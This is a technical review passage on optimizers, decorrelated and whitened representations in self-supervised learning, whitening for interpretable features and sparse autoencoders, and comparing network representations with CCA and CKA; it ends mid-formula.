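Learning weak features early helps when the task depends on them. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits whose colour dominated the variance of the images and matched the label 99% of the time. Performance on the rare digits with the wrong colour improved sooner with Muon than with two similar optimizers that lack its spectral step. Muon also did better on the rare classes of an image dataset in which common classes had 20 times as many examples. These results are consistent with the bright-pixel case.

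Muon's advantage over Adam is less consistent than its advantage over SGD. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, Muon beat SGD on the worst-performing groups in both datasets, but Adam was slightly better than Muon at classifying sentence pairs and eventually about equal to it on photographs of faces. Small language models trained on children's stories learned both rare and common words faster with Muon than with Adam.

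Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, directly tested how well Adam and Muon learn rare facts. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared often while most appeared rarely. Both optimizers learned the frequent people almost perfectly, but Muon learned the rare ones faster and more evenly. They model a weight matrix that stores facts as a sum of components, one per fact. Common facts have larger gradients, but Muon takes equal steps for all the components.

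They also trained the model on ordinary web text, where Muon reached a validation loss of 3.57 and Adam 3.92. They regard the feed-forward layers and the attention layers' value and output matrices as the model's memory for facts, and using Muon only for those parts gave a loss of 3.59.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, also found that language models of 124 and 354 million parameters handled corrupted text better and adapted better to new tasks when trained with Muon rather than Adam. However, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports a test in which models trained with Muon memorized more of the corrupted data and less of the clean data than those trained with AdamW or SGD, despite having the lowest training loss. Fast learning of rare examples may therefore include memorizing errors.

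### Equal singular values explain only part of the gain

Frans and colleagues compared optimizers on a 162-million-parameter language model, tuning four settings separately for each. Muon's loss was only 0.018 lower than Adam's, though Muon needed 80–83% as many steps to reach the same loss. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the gap in loss was 0.36. The models were about the same size, but the data and training settings differed, so the advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

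The comparison separates equalizing singular values from variance adaptation, which divides each entry of an update by its typical size over past steps. Signum, the simplest optimizer in the table, uses only the sign of each entry.

| Optimizer | Equalizes singular values | Variance adaptation | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signum | No | No | 3.006 |
| Adam | No | Yes | 2.982 |
| Muon | Yes | No | 2.964 |
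| AdaMuon | Before adaptation | Yes | 2.950 |
| SOAP | Roughly | Yes | 2.946 |

Equalizing the singular values of updates, as Muon does, lowers the loss by 0.042 compared with Signum, and adding variance adaptation to Muon lowers it by another 0.014. But more equal singular values don't guarantee a lower loss. SOAP had the lowest loss, even though the largest singular value of its updates was two to three times the average, while Muon's was almost equal to the average and Adam's was about 12 times the average. Running more Newton–Schulz iterations didn't bring Muon's loss down to SOAP's.

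Correlated activations may account for some of SOAP's advantage. Correcting only the input side of each weight matrix kept most of SOAP's gain. When Frans and colleagues applied SOAP to one type of matrix at a time, the largest gain came from a feed-forward matrix that receives 3,072 activations. The model computes these activations from only 768 coordinates, so they are probably highly correlated.

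## Decorrelated embeddings in self-supervised learning

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on unlabelled data before anyone has chosen a task, and researchers later fit linear probes to its frozen output. Some self-supervised methods decorrelate the dimensions of that output to stop the network from producing the same output for every input. A more recent argument is that uncorrelated dimensions with equal variances are also the best preparation for an unknown task.

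### Two views and collapse

A common method makes two views of each image, for instance by cropping it at random and changing its colours. An encoder network turns each view into an embedding, and training pulls each image's two embeddings together. To make them match, the encoder has to encode what the views share, such as a dog, and discard the differences in crop and colour.

An encoder can also make embeddings match by outputting the same vector for every image. This failure is called complete collapse, and Gögl and Yau (2026) note in *Var-JEPA* that such constant encoders reach a loss of zero. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings still differ but vary along only some of the available directions.

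Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the embedding of one view from that of another. Many avoid collapse by using a slowly updated copy of the encoder to compute one of the embeddings, which they treat as a fixed target. Gögl and Yau point out that this may work in practice but leaves the constant embedding as a solution to the objective.

### Preventing collapse by decorrelation

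Around 2021, several groups controlled the covariance of the embeddings to prevent collapse. Ermolov and colleagues' W-MSE whitens each batch of embeddings before comparing the views, so the embeddings can't all be equal. Zbontar and colleagues' Barlow Twins correlates each coordinate of one view's embedding with each coordinate of the other's. Its loss pushes the correlations between matching coordinates toward 1 and the rest toward 0.

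*The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (2026) describes the three loss terms in Bardes and colleagues' VICReg. One pulls the views together, one decorrelates the coordinates, and one penalizes any coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch is too small. Bardes and colleagues considered it crucial to use the standard deviation instead of the variance in this last term. With a target of at least 1 for the standard deviation s, the penalty 1 − s has a slope of magnitude 1 however small s is. The slope of 1 − s² has magnitude 2s, which is only 0.02 at s = 0.01, so that penalty does little to prevent collapse once the embeddings are close to it.

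*The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* compared VICReg's standard deviation penalty with a variance penalty, keeping everything else the same. Training collapsed with either penalty when its weight was low enough, but the variance penalty needed a weight 35 to 130 times higher to prevent collapse. At the default weight, the two did equally well.

### Adding a whitening layer to six methods

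In *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning*, Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth (2024) added a whitening layer to the end of the encoder in six self-supervised methods. They used the iterative approximation to ZCA whitening that Huang's team developed. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth trained two small convolutional networks with each method on three image datasets, then fitted linear probes. The table gives the range of changes in probe accuracy across the datasets, in percentage points.

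| Method | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXtV2-Pico |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | +1.2 to +1.5 | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| SwAV | +0.5 to +1.1 | +2.3 to +63.9 |
| SimCLR | +0.1 to +0.8 | 0.0 to +2.8 |
| DINO | +1.1 to +3.0 | −3.6 to +0.9 |
| VICReg | 0.0 to +0.4 | −3.0 to +1.2 |
| Barlow Twins | +0.1 to +0.4 | −0.4 to 0.0 |

Whitening raised accuracy in 30 of the 36 cases, so "consistently" is a little strong. All six drops were with the ConvNeXt network, and only the ResNet results average several runs. The gain of 63.9 points comes from a SwAV network that collapsed without whitening, with an accuracy of 13.8%. Barlow Twins already decorrelates the embeddings through its loss, and its accuracy changed by less than half a point in every case. BYOL, whose loss has no decorrelation term, always gained at least a point.

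Whitening helped BYOL even more with a nearest-neighbour classifier, by 2.7 to 5.3 points. Such a classifier depends on distances between features, which whitening changes directly. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth whitened the features both during training and when fitting the probes, so their results don't show whether the encoders learned better features or whitening only put the features in coordinates that suit the probes better.

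### Equal variances and the worst case

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution if the later task is unknown. For linear probes, they prove two lemmas comparing embeddings that contain the same features and have the same total variance, but spread that variance either equally or unequally across directions.

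The first lemma concerns the bias from a ridge penalty (a penalty on squared weights), which shrinks coefficients most along low-variance directions. When the variances are unequal, the smallest is below the average, so a task that depends on that direction has more bias than it would if all directions had the average variance. In the two-feature example, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1, a penalty of 0.1 keeps 50% of the coefficient along the low-variance direction, compared with 91% if both variances are 1.

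However, unequal variances are better if the task depends only on the strong direction, where the probe loses 5% of the coefficient instead of 9%. The lemma proves only that some task does worse with unequal variances. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) shows more precisely that, for Gaussian embeddings with a given total variance, only equal variances minimize the prediction error from bias on the worst possible task. If the quantity to predict has variance 1, the error from bias is 0.25 when the quantity lies along the weak direction, 0.0025 when it lies along the strong one, and 0.008 along either when the variances are equal.

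If both directions are equally likely to matter, the average error with unequal variances is 0.126, so equal variances are better on average too. This is consistent with Yoshida and Nitanda's transfer experiment, in which treating all directions equally worked best when the next task was unknown.

In the second lemma, the sampling variances of the estimated coefficients in a probe without a penalty add up to a multiple of the sum of 1/λ. This sum is smallest when all the λ are equal. In the example, it is 10.5 when the λ are unequal and 2 when they are equal.

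This lemma is less relevant to accuracy than it looks, because the very noisy coefficient on the weak direction multiplies a feature that hardly varies, and the two effects cancel in the predictions. An unpenalized least-squares probe makes the same predictions on whitened data. The noise matters if someone wants to interpret the coefficient or apply the probe to new data that vary more along the weak direction.

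Both lemmas hold the features fixed and change only their scale. A researcher could get the same benefit by whitening the frozen embeddings before fitting the probe. The lemmas don't show that training toward equal variances makes an encoder learn better features.

### Why a Gaussian

Equal variances do not determine the shape of the distribution. To address this, Balestriero and LeCun analyze nonlinear probes, including one that predicts a label by averaging the labels of all training examples within a small radius. If the examples are denser on one side of a point, the average leans toward the labels on that side. This bias depends on how steeply the labels and the logarithm of the density p change in the same direction.

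They assume that the labels are equally likely to change in any direction. The part of the average squared bias that depends on the distribution is then proportional to its Fisher information,

J(p) = ∫ ‖∇ log p(z)‖² p(z) dz.

Among distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the smallest J, which equals the sum of 1/λ over the matrix's eigenvalues λ. For a given total variance, that sum is smallest when all directions have the same variance, so the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution under these assumptions. For kernel probes, which take a weighted average of labels, the corresponding theorem shows that the isotropic Gaussian minimizes an upper bound on the bias.

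These results hold for small neighbourhoods and smooth densities. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* points out that an encoder mapping each text to one fixed point doesn't necessarily produce a smooth density.

The assumption that no direction is favoured matters more. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) studies embeddings of two kinds of data, such as images and text, and shows that tasks involving both need a different target distribution. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) uses a matrix H to describe the structure of the tasks the embeddings are later used for, and finds that the covariance with the best worst-case performance is proportional to H⁻¹. It also argues that when H is unknown, there is no natural choice of fixed shape for the covariance.

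Equal variances can be unhelpful for planning. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) analyses encoders for systems that plan by predicting the result of each action. When there is little noise, training toward isotropic embeddings makes distances between embeddings equal to distances between whitened states. Suppose a robot's position varies by ten metres along a corridor and one metre across it. After whitening, a one-metre error across the corridor counts as much as a ten-metre error along it, whether or not this suits the robot's goal.

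### How SIGReg works

Testing directly whether thousands of embedding coordinates jointly follow a Gaussian is expensive. Balestriero and LeCun instead propose sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization (SIGReg), which tests one direction at a time:

1. Choose random directions, 1,024 by default, and project the batch of embeddings onto each.
2. For each direction, average e^(itx) over the projected values x and compare the result with e^(−t²/2), its value for a standard normal distribution, at several values of t. This is the Epps–Pulley test.
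3. Average the discrepancies over the directions and add them to the loss. By default, SIGReg has a weight of 0.05, and the term that pulls the views together has a weight of 0.95.

Training uses new directions at every step. The justification is the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are the same if their projections agree in every direction. The computation required grows only linearly with the batch size and the number of coordinates.

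SIGReg checks the shape of each projection's distribution as well as its mean and standard deviation. If it checked only that the mean was 0 and the standard deviation 1, it would become VICReg as the number of directions grew. The shape check can reject data that are already white. For example, let x₁ be standard normal and let x₂ equal x₁ or −x₁ with equal probability. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, but every point lies on one of two crossing lines. When the points are projected onto the diagonal, half of them land exactly on zero, which no normal distribution would produce.

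Balestriero and LeCun call the combined method LeJEPA. It needs neither a fixed target nor a slowly updated copy of the encoder. They trained about 50 architectures on a ten-class subset of ImageNet without changing the method, and linear probes reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy on all of them. On the full ImageNet, their best probe reached 79%.

On eight other datasets, probes fitted with all the training labels averaged 79.5% accuracy on a LeJEPA network of 304 million parameters. The average was 78.5% for I-JEPA, an earlier method, with a network twice as large that had trained for three times as many epochs. An improved version of I-JEPA averaged 80.7%. These results show that LeJEPA trains reliably, but the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the accuracy to the Gaussian target.

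### Collapsed batches that pass the test

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, first checked whether SIGReg can detect dimensional collapse. They generated batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates, confined each batch to a random subspace, and minimized its SIGReg value by gradient descent. They then tested the batches against a SIGReg threshold that 95% of truly Gaussian batches pass. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

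A random direction in 64 dimensions mixes all of them, so losing a quarter of the dimensions has little effect on the variance along it. If the remaining 48 have equal variance and the total variance is unchanged, the variance along a random direction is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. But even for Gaussian data, a variance estimated from 256 examples has a standard error of 0.09, which is nearly as large. Larger batches reduce this sampling error, but testing more directions does not. With 1,024 examples, SIGReg rejected the batches confined to 48 dimensions.

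*Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) also reports dimensional collapse in LeJEPA but explains it differently. Most projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian whatever the data's shape, so the number of random directions needed to find a clearly non-Gaussian projection grows exponentially with the dimension. Balestriero and LeCun had argued that smooth distributions and new directions at every step avoid this problem.

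The optimized batches show what SIGReg can miss, but ordinary training might not produce such embeddings, so Das and Chaudhari also measured the participation ratio of trained embeddings. This ratio is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the eigenvectors. It equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are equal. For two dimensions with variances of 1.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.1 instead of 2.

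For 64-dimensional LeJEPA embeddings of 10,000 validation images, the ratio was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40 at the end of training. A sample of this size from an isotropic distribution, which is LeJEPA's target, would give about 63.6, so the embeddings were still not isotropic when training ended.

### Length and direction

In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, a property that decorrelation doesn't require. Das and Chaudhari show that this independence conflicts with what they call the alignment term, the part of the loss that pulls views together.

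Suppose all views of an image have embeddings of the same length ρ, and let D measure how much their directions disagree. The image then contributes ρ²D to the alignment term. Gaussian vectors in 256 dimensions have lengths of about 16, so take lengths of 15 and 17 for two images, one with D = 0.1 and a more ambiguous one with D = 0.3. The total is 109.2 if the ambiguous image has the longer embeddings and 96.4 if it has the shorter ones. The alignment term is therefore lower when ambiguous images have short embeddings.

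An image's ambiguity depends on the direction of its embedding. Views of a typical ferret have similar embeddings, near the average direction for ferrets, while an image that could belong to either of two classes tends to lie between them, and its views' embeddings differ more. Since length depends on ambiguity, it also depends on direction. Das and Chaudhari found this pattern in encoders trained with SIGReg, even though length and direction are independent in SIGReg's target distribution.

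To test whether it is worth enforcing independence between an embedding's length and its direction, they split the Gaussian target into three penalties. The first matches the distribution of lengths to that of Gaussian vectors. The second does the same for the inner products between the directions of different images, which makes the directions uniform. The third penalizes dependence between length and direction. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for 100 epochs with three random seeds. The last column gives the dependence between length and direction relative to how much it varies when lengths are randomly shuffled among the images.

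| Regularizer | Linear-probe accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% | 86.8 |
| All three penalties | 80.0% | 18.7 |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.0% | 114.7 |

Matching the Gaussian more strictly raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and dropping the independence penalty raised it by another 1.0. The second comparison is a cleaner test of the Gaussian target because only the independence penalty changes, but part of the difference could come from the difficulty of optimizing an additional penalty.

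This experiment doesn't count against decorrelation, because the embeddings Das and Chaudhari prefer have nearly equal variance in every direction. They use "isotropic" to mean the full isotropic Gaussian, which is a stronger condition. They prove that if the embeddings' lengths and directions each have the right distribution, the variances stay close to 1 however lengths and directions depend on each other. In 256 dimensions, every eigenvalue of the matrix of average products between coordinates (the covariance matrix, apart from a small correction for the mean) lies between 0.88 and 1.12.

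In the 64-dimensional experiment, the version without the independence penalty also had a higher participation ratio (49 to 53) than LeJEPA. The more accurate regularizer therefore produced embeddings that were closer to white, but isolating the effect of this would require varying the covariance while keeping the rest of the distribution fixed, which the experiments don't do.

The theory also applies to different features from the ones probed. The regularizers act on the output of a projector, a small network on top of the encoder, but Das and Chaudhari fit their probes to the encoder's own features. Those features may not be isotropic even when the projector's outputs are.

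Their final method, PolarReg, keeps the same aims for length and direction but replaces the two penalties with a target position for each embedding, so the same settings work across batch sizes and dimensions. It reached 82.4% on ImageNet-100. On the full ImageNet, a large vision transformer trained with PolarReg for 400 epochs reached 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA. A smaller transformer reached 76.7%, below the 79.8% of iBOT, an older method that relies on the kind of heuristics LeJEPA was meant to replace.

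The dependence on direction also makes an embedding's length a useful measure of confidence. When Das and Chaudhari kept only the 10% of ImageNet validation images with the longest embeddings, the smaller network's probe accuracy rose from 76.7% to 91.8%. Dividing every embedding by its length would discard this information.

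## Whitening to obtain readable features

A network is easier to understand when each coordinate of its activations stands for something people can name, such as airplanes. Ordinary coordinates rarely do, because networks spread information about one thing over many coordinates. Concept Whitening addresses this by adding a whitening layer to an image classifier and assigning some of the layer's coordinates to labelled concepts. A more recent approach whitens a language model's activations, then uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find features in them without using labels.

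### Why concept directions can mislead

Researchers often look for a concept in a trained network by finding its direction, for example with a linear probe that separates images of beds from other images, and may then compare it with the directions of other concepts. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes two ways this can go wrong. If the activations aren't centred, every concept lies in roughly the same direction from the origin. If they are centred but correlated, the data form an elongated cloud, and unrelated concepts can lie toward the same end of it.

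Suppose that, on the two features with a correlation of 0.9, images of beds average (1, 0.63) and images of books average (0.63, 1). The cosine similarity of these averages is 0.90, so the concepts look almost identical. Standardization doesn't help here, but whitening makes the averages perpendicular by shrinking the direction they share and stretching the one in which they differ.

### How Concept Whitening trains its axes

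A Concept Whitening layer takes the place of one batch normalization layer and computes

QᵀW(z − μ),

where z is the activation, μ is the mean and W is the ZCA matrix, approximated by iterative normalization. Q is a rotation, which leaves the data white, so training can choose it to line up the axes with concepts.

This requires example images of each concept, which can come from a separate dataset. If mⱼ is the average whitened activation for concept j, and qⱼ is the axis assigned to it, training tries to maximize the sum of the products qⱼᵀmⱼ while keeping the axes perpendicular. It alternates between two steps:

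1. Train the network to classify images for 20 batches, with Q fixed.
2. Update Q on the concept images, with everything else fixed. The update formula always produces another rotation.

The concept images therefore determine where the axes point but only indirectly affect what the earlier layers learn to represent. Axes without an assigned concept remain unlabelled.

### Accuracy and concept purity

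Chen and colleagues replaced one normalization layer in each of four classifiers already trained on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then trained each classifier for one more pass through the data, using three concepts at a time from a set of 80 object types. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. For example, an 18-layer residual network fell from 54.5% to 53.9%.

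Chen and colleagues measured how well the layer separated seven concepts by dividing the similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 with batch normalization and 0.35 with Concept Whitening. Training an ordinary network to classify both the concepts and the scenes lowered it only to 0.85. They conclude that a network can tell concepts apart without giving them perpendicular directions.

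An axis's purity is its AUROC for distinguishing its own concept from the other 79 object types. In a late layer, the AUROC was 0.99 for airplanes, 0.97 for people and 0.91 for beds. In the second layer, it was 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69. Over 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than the best single filters of ordinary networks and than concept directions fitted after training. However, the fitted directions may have been at a disadvantage, because they were trained to separate cropped objects from whole scenes but tested on separating cropped objects from each other.

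An axis can also respond to something other than the concept it is labeled with. In the second layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and a picture of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis.

The labelled axes may not matter most to the network's decisions. Chen and colleagues measured an axis's importance by shuffling its values among images and checking how much the loss rose. In a classifier of skin lesions, the axis for patients under 20 had almost no effect, while the axis for lesions of at least 10 millimetres mattered more than most of the 512 axes. The most important axis had no label, but it seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also use to recognize melanoma.

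### Sparse autoencoders

Concept Whitening needs a list of concepts in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own features. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few learned directions:

f = σ(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The list f usually has many more entries than x, but most of them are zero for any given input. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Training minimizes

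‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁,

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and α controls how strongly training favours sparse solutions. This is the loss for ReLU autoencoders, in which σ sets negative values to zero. Top-K autoencoders instead keep only the k largest features and don't need the penalty.

Squared error gives high-variance directions the most weight. In the two-feature example, an autoencoder that ignores the weak direction still explains 95% of the variance. Variance is even more concentrated in language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. The cause is massive activations, unusually large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed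 33% of the variance outside that direction.

The dominant direction also makes features less reproducible, since many different sets of features can add up to it. Delisle and Tan trained Top-K autoencoders repeatedly from different random starting points and ranked features by how much removing them harmed the language model. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run. Among 50 random features, 19 to 27 would have no close match.

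### Whitening before the autoencoder

Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, applied PCA whitening to activations from two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They computed the whitening matrix once, trained sparse autoencoders on the whitened activations and undid the whitening on the output. The settings they list give 12 pairs of ReLU autoencoders and 8 pairs of Top-K autoencoders. In each pair, one autoencoder was trained with whitening and the other without, on 500 million tokens.

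They compared the pairs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, using five of its metrics:

- **Sparse probing** is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single most informative feature to detect a property of the text.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance with only male doctors. It measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the 20 features most closely tied to the irrelevant attribute.
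- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the 20 features most important for detecting one class, and measures how much more this harms the classifier for that class than the classifiers for others.
- **Explained variance** is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces.
- **The prediction score** measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations.

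| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Prediction score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

The abstract and introduction emphasize improved interpretability, and the introduction reports gains of 7.3% in sparse probing, 54% in spurious correlation removal and 372% in targeted probe perturbation. The first figure is for Top-K autoencoders (ReLU autoencoders gained 7.15%), and the other two are for ReLU autoencoders. The 372% is so large mainly because the baseline was close to zero. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation did not change significantly for Top-K autoencoders, but even without whitening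 these scored higher on both metrics than ReLU autoencoders with whitening.

Reconstruction got worse on both measures for both types. Unexplained variance grew by 22% for ReLU and 26% for Top-K, although the fall in explained variance looks small.

### How reliable the gains are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises against using the two metrics with the largest gains. Chanin tested them on autoencoders trained on synthetic data with known features. When the tests removed ten features, scores on targeted probe perturbation barely correlated with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. For autoencoders trained on a real language model, scores on both metrics fell with longer training when the tests removed 500 features.

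Sparse probing did better, with a correlation of 0.70 with true quality in the simplest synthetic test when each classifier used one feature. Whitening raised the sparse probing score by about 0.055, more than the 0.035 that Chanin estimates is needed for a reliable difference between two single measurements. This improvement is therefore the best evidence that whitening makes features more readable.

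Even so, some of that improvement might not require an autoencoder. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) picked the best single feature for detecting labels such as emotions and news topics. In all 18 settings, individual coordinates from a simple rotation of the activations outperformed the features of an autoencoder trained on those coordinates. Saraswatula and Klindt don't report how well the whitened coordinates alone would do.

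### Features that occur together

The main objection to decorrelating activations for readability is that real features are often correlated. For example, photographs of airplanes usually contain sky. Suppose the average whitened activations for "airplane" and "sky" have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. Concept Whitening requires axes 90 degrees apart, so the best fit places each axis 15 degrees away from its concept's average activation. Sky images then have an average value of 0.26 on the airplane axis, even if none of them contains an airplane.

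Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for some tasks, since concepts such as airplanes and sky are related. They suggest assigning such concepts to a group of axes that may correlate with each other, while keeping different groups uncorrelated. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) extends the method with knowledge of how concepts are related.

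The objection applies differently to sparse autoencoders. Whitening makes the coordinates of their input uncorrelated, but the learned features can still have directions at any angle and can still occur together. What matters is why the input was correlated, and there are two possible reasons:

- **Overlapping directions.** Two independent features with directions (1, 0.63) and (0.63, 1) produce a correlation of 0.9 between the coordinates. Whitening puts the features at right angles, which makes them easier to separate.
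- **Co-occurrence.** Two features with perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), produce the same correlation if they usually occur together. Whitening pushes their directions apart to an angle of 154 degrees.

The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so whitening applies the same transformation to both. In the second case, this can make a ReLU autoencoder more likely to merge the features. Suppose feature directions have length 1 and both features have strength 1. Without whitening, representing them separately adds 2 to the ‖f‖₁ penalty, compared with 1.41 for a single merged feature. After whitening, the figures are 4.59 and 1.03, so merging reduces the penalty much more. Top-K autoencoders don't have this penalty, though a merged feature always uses one of the k places instead of two.

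Saraswatula and Klindt support whitening with a simulation that mixes two sparse sources through a random matrix. The sparsest solution recovers the true sources on whitened data but may not on the original data. The simulation tests sources whose directions overlap, but it doesn't vary how often the sources occur together.

Autoencoders trained without whitening can also mix features that occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in a toy model that an autoencoder allowed to use too few features at once mixes correlated features but not uncorrelated ones. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that autoencoders with too few features overall can merge positively correlated ones, depending on the sparsity penalty, while an autoencoder with enough features learns them correctly.

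### Noise in weak directions

Saraswatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction got worse because whitening gives every direction equal importance, including those that are mostly noise. Sampling error in the covariance matrix is probably a smaller problem. They used 32,768 activations for Gemma's 2,304 coordinates, so the random matrix formula predicts that whitening would stretch truly white data by a factor of at most 1.36.

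However, their explanation is hard to reconcile with their method. They say they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, in which case high-variance directions would still count most during training. Xiao and Wilson show that it matters where the rescaling happens. They created synthetic data from known sparse features, stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others, and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 when they trained on the stretched data without correction, 0.63 when they corrected only the error measure, and 0.82 when they also corrected the autoencoder's input.

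Delisle and Tan compared whitening with a simpler method, which removes the strongest direction before training and adds it back to the output. The table shows the share of variance that Top-K autoencoders left unexplained outside that direction. The last column compares total error with and without whitening.

| Model | Standard | Whitened | Strongest direction removed | Total error with whitening |
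|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 1.13 times as high |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221 | 0.218 | 0.219 | 1.05 times as high |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323 | 0.196 | 0.202 | 2.4 times as high |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.195 | 1.12 times as high |

Whitening helped substantially only for Qwen, and removing one direction helped nearly as much while also lowering the total error. Removing the direction also made important features more reproducible. In the models where the top 50 features had been less reproducible than average, the share of those features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

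The similarity of the two methods for Qwen is less surprising given the ridge term, which Delisle and Tan set to 0.0001 times the largest eigenvalue. The strongest direction has about 2.8 million times the variance of an average other direction. With this ridge, whitening reduces that ratio to about 280 but barely changes the relative sizes of most weak directions. It therefore mainly shrinks the strongest direction, and the experiment provides little evidence about full whitening.

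Other results from 2026 also show drawbacks to whitening. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a whitened error measure as a control, which increased the distortion of what decoders read from the activations by about 12%. In one of Xiao and Wilson's tests, on the language model SmolLM2, autoencoders with eight active features explained 64% of the variance when trained on ordinary activations but only 22% with ZCA whitening. But in a smaller test with much longer training, ZCA gave the best reconstruction of the methods they compared, so part of its disadvantage may come from stopping training too early.

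Xiao and Wilson's synthetic data also show that no single scaling is always best. Undoing the stretch raised the similarity to the true features from 0.50 to 0.84 when they created the sparse features before stretching the data, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they created the features directly in the stretched coordinates. With a real language model, nobody knows in advance which coordinates the features are sparse in.

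## Comparing two networks with and without whitening

Suppose two networks have the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They may classify images equally well, but the 12th unit of a layer in one network generally doesn't correspond to the 12th unit of that layer in the other. To check whether the networks represent inputs similarly, researchers run both on the same inputs and compare the two sets of activations. Whitening the activations first can completely change the result, because every direction then counts equally, regardless of its original variance.

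### Which differences to ignore

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so applying any invertible matrix to the activations and its inverse to the weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove a related result for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. If two such models assign the same probabilities to every output, and the possible outputs are diverse enough, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. This suggests that a measure of similarity between representations should ignore all such maps, including whitening.

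In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, so stretching a direction can change what a network learns from it. They also found that networks with different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, and a measure that ignores variance can't take this similarity into account.

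*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that choosing which differences between representations count is part of the claim a researcher makes. Any invertible map preserves the number of dimensions that the activations span, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve all angles. Yao and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on a shared representation, without first making this choice.

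### CCA and CKA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) pairs directions in the two networks regardless of their variance. It first picks one direction in each network so that the activations' scores along them correlate as strongly as possible over the n inputs. It then finds another such pair whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until the smaller representation has no directions left. A common summary is the mean of the squared correlations.

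Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inputs instead of directions. For each network, one subtracts the mean activation and puts the inner products of all pairs of inputs into an n × n matrix, K for one network and L for the other. CKA is the cosine between these matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = tr(KL)/√(tr(K²) tr(L²)).

It equals 1 when the two networks give the same pattern of similarities among the inputs, up to scale.

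Kornblith and colleagues show how the two measures are related. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th eigenvector of one network's covariance matrix, λ′ⱼ the variance along the j-th eigenvector of the other's, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the scores along these two directions. Then

mean squared CCA = Σ rᵢⱼ²/p,

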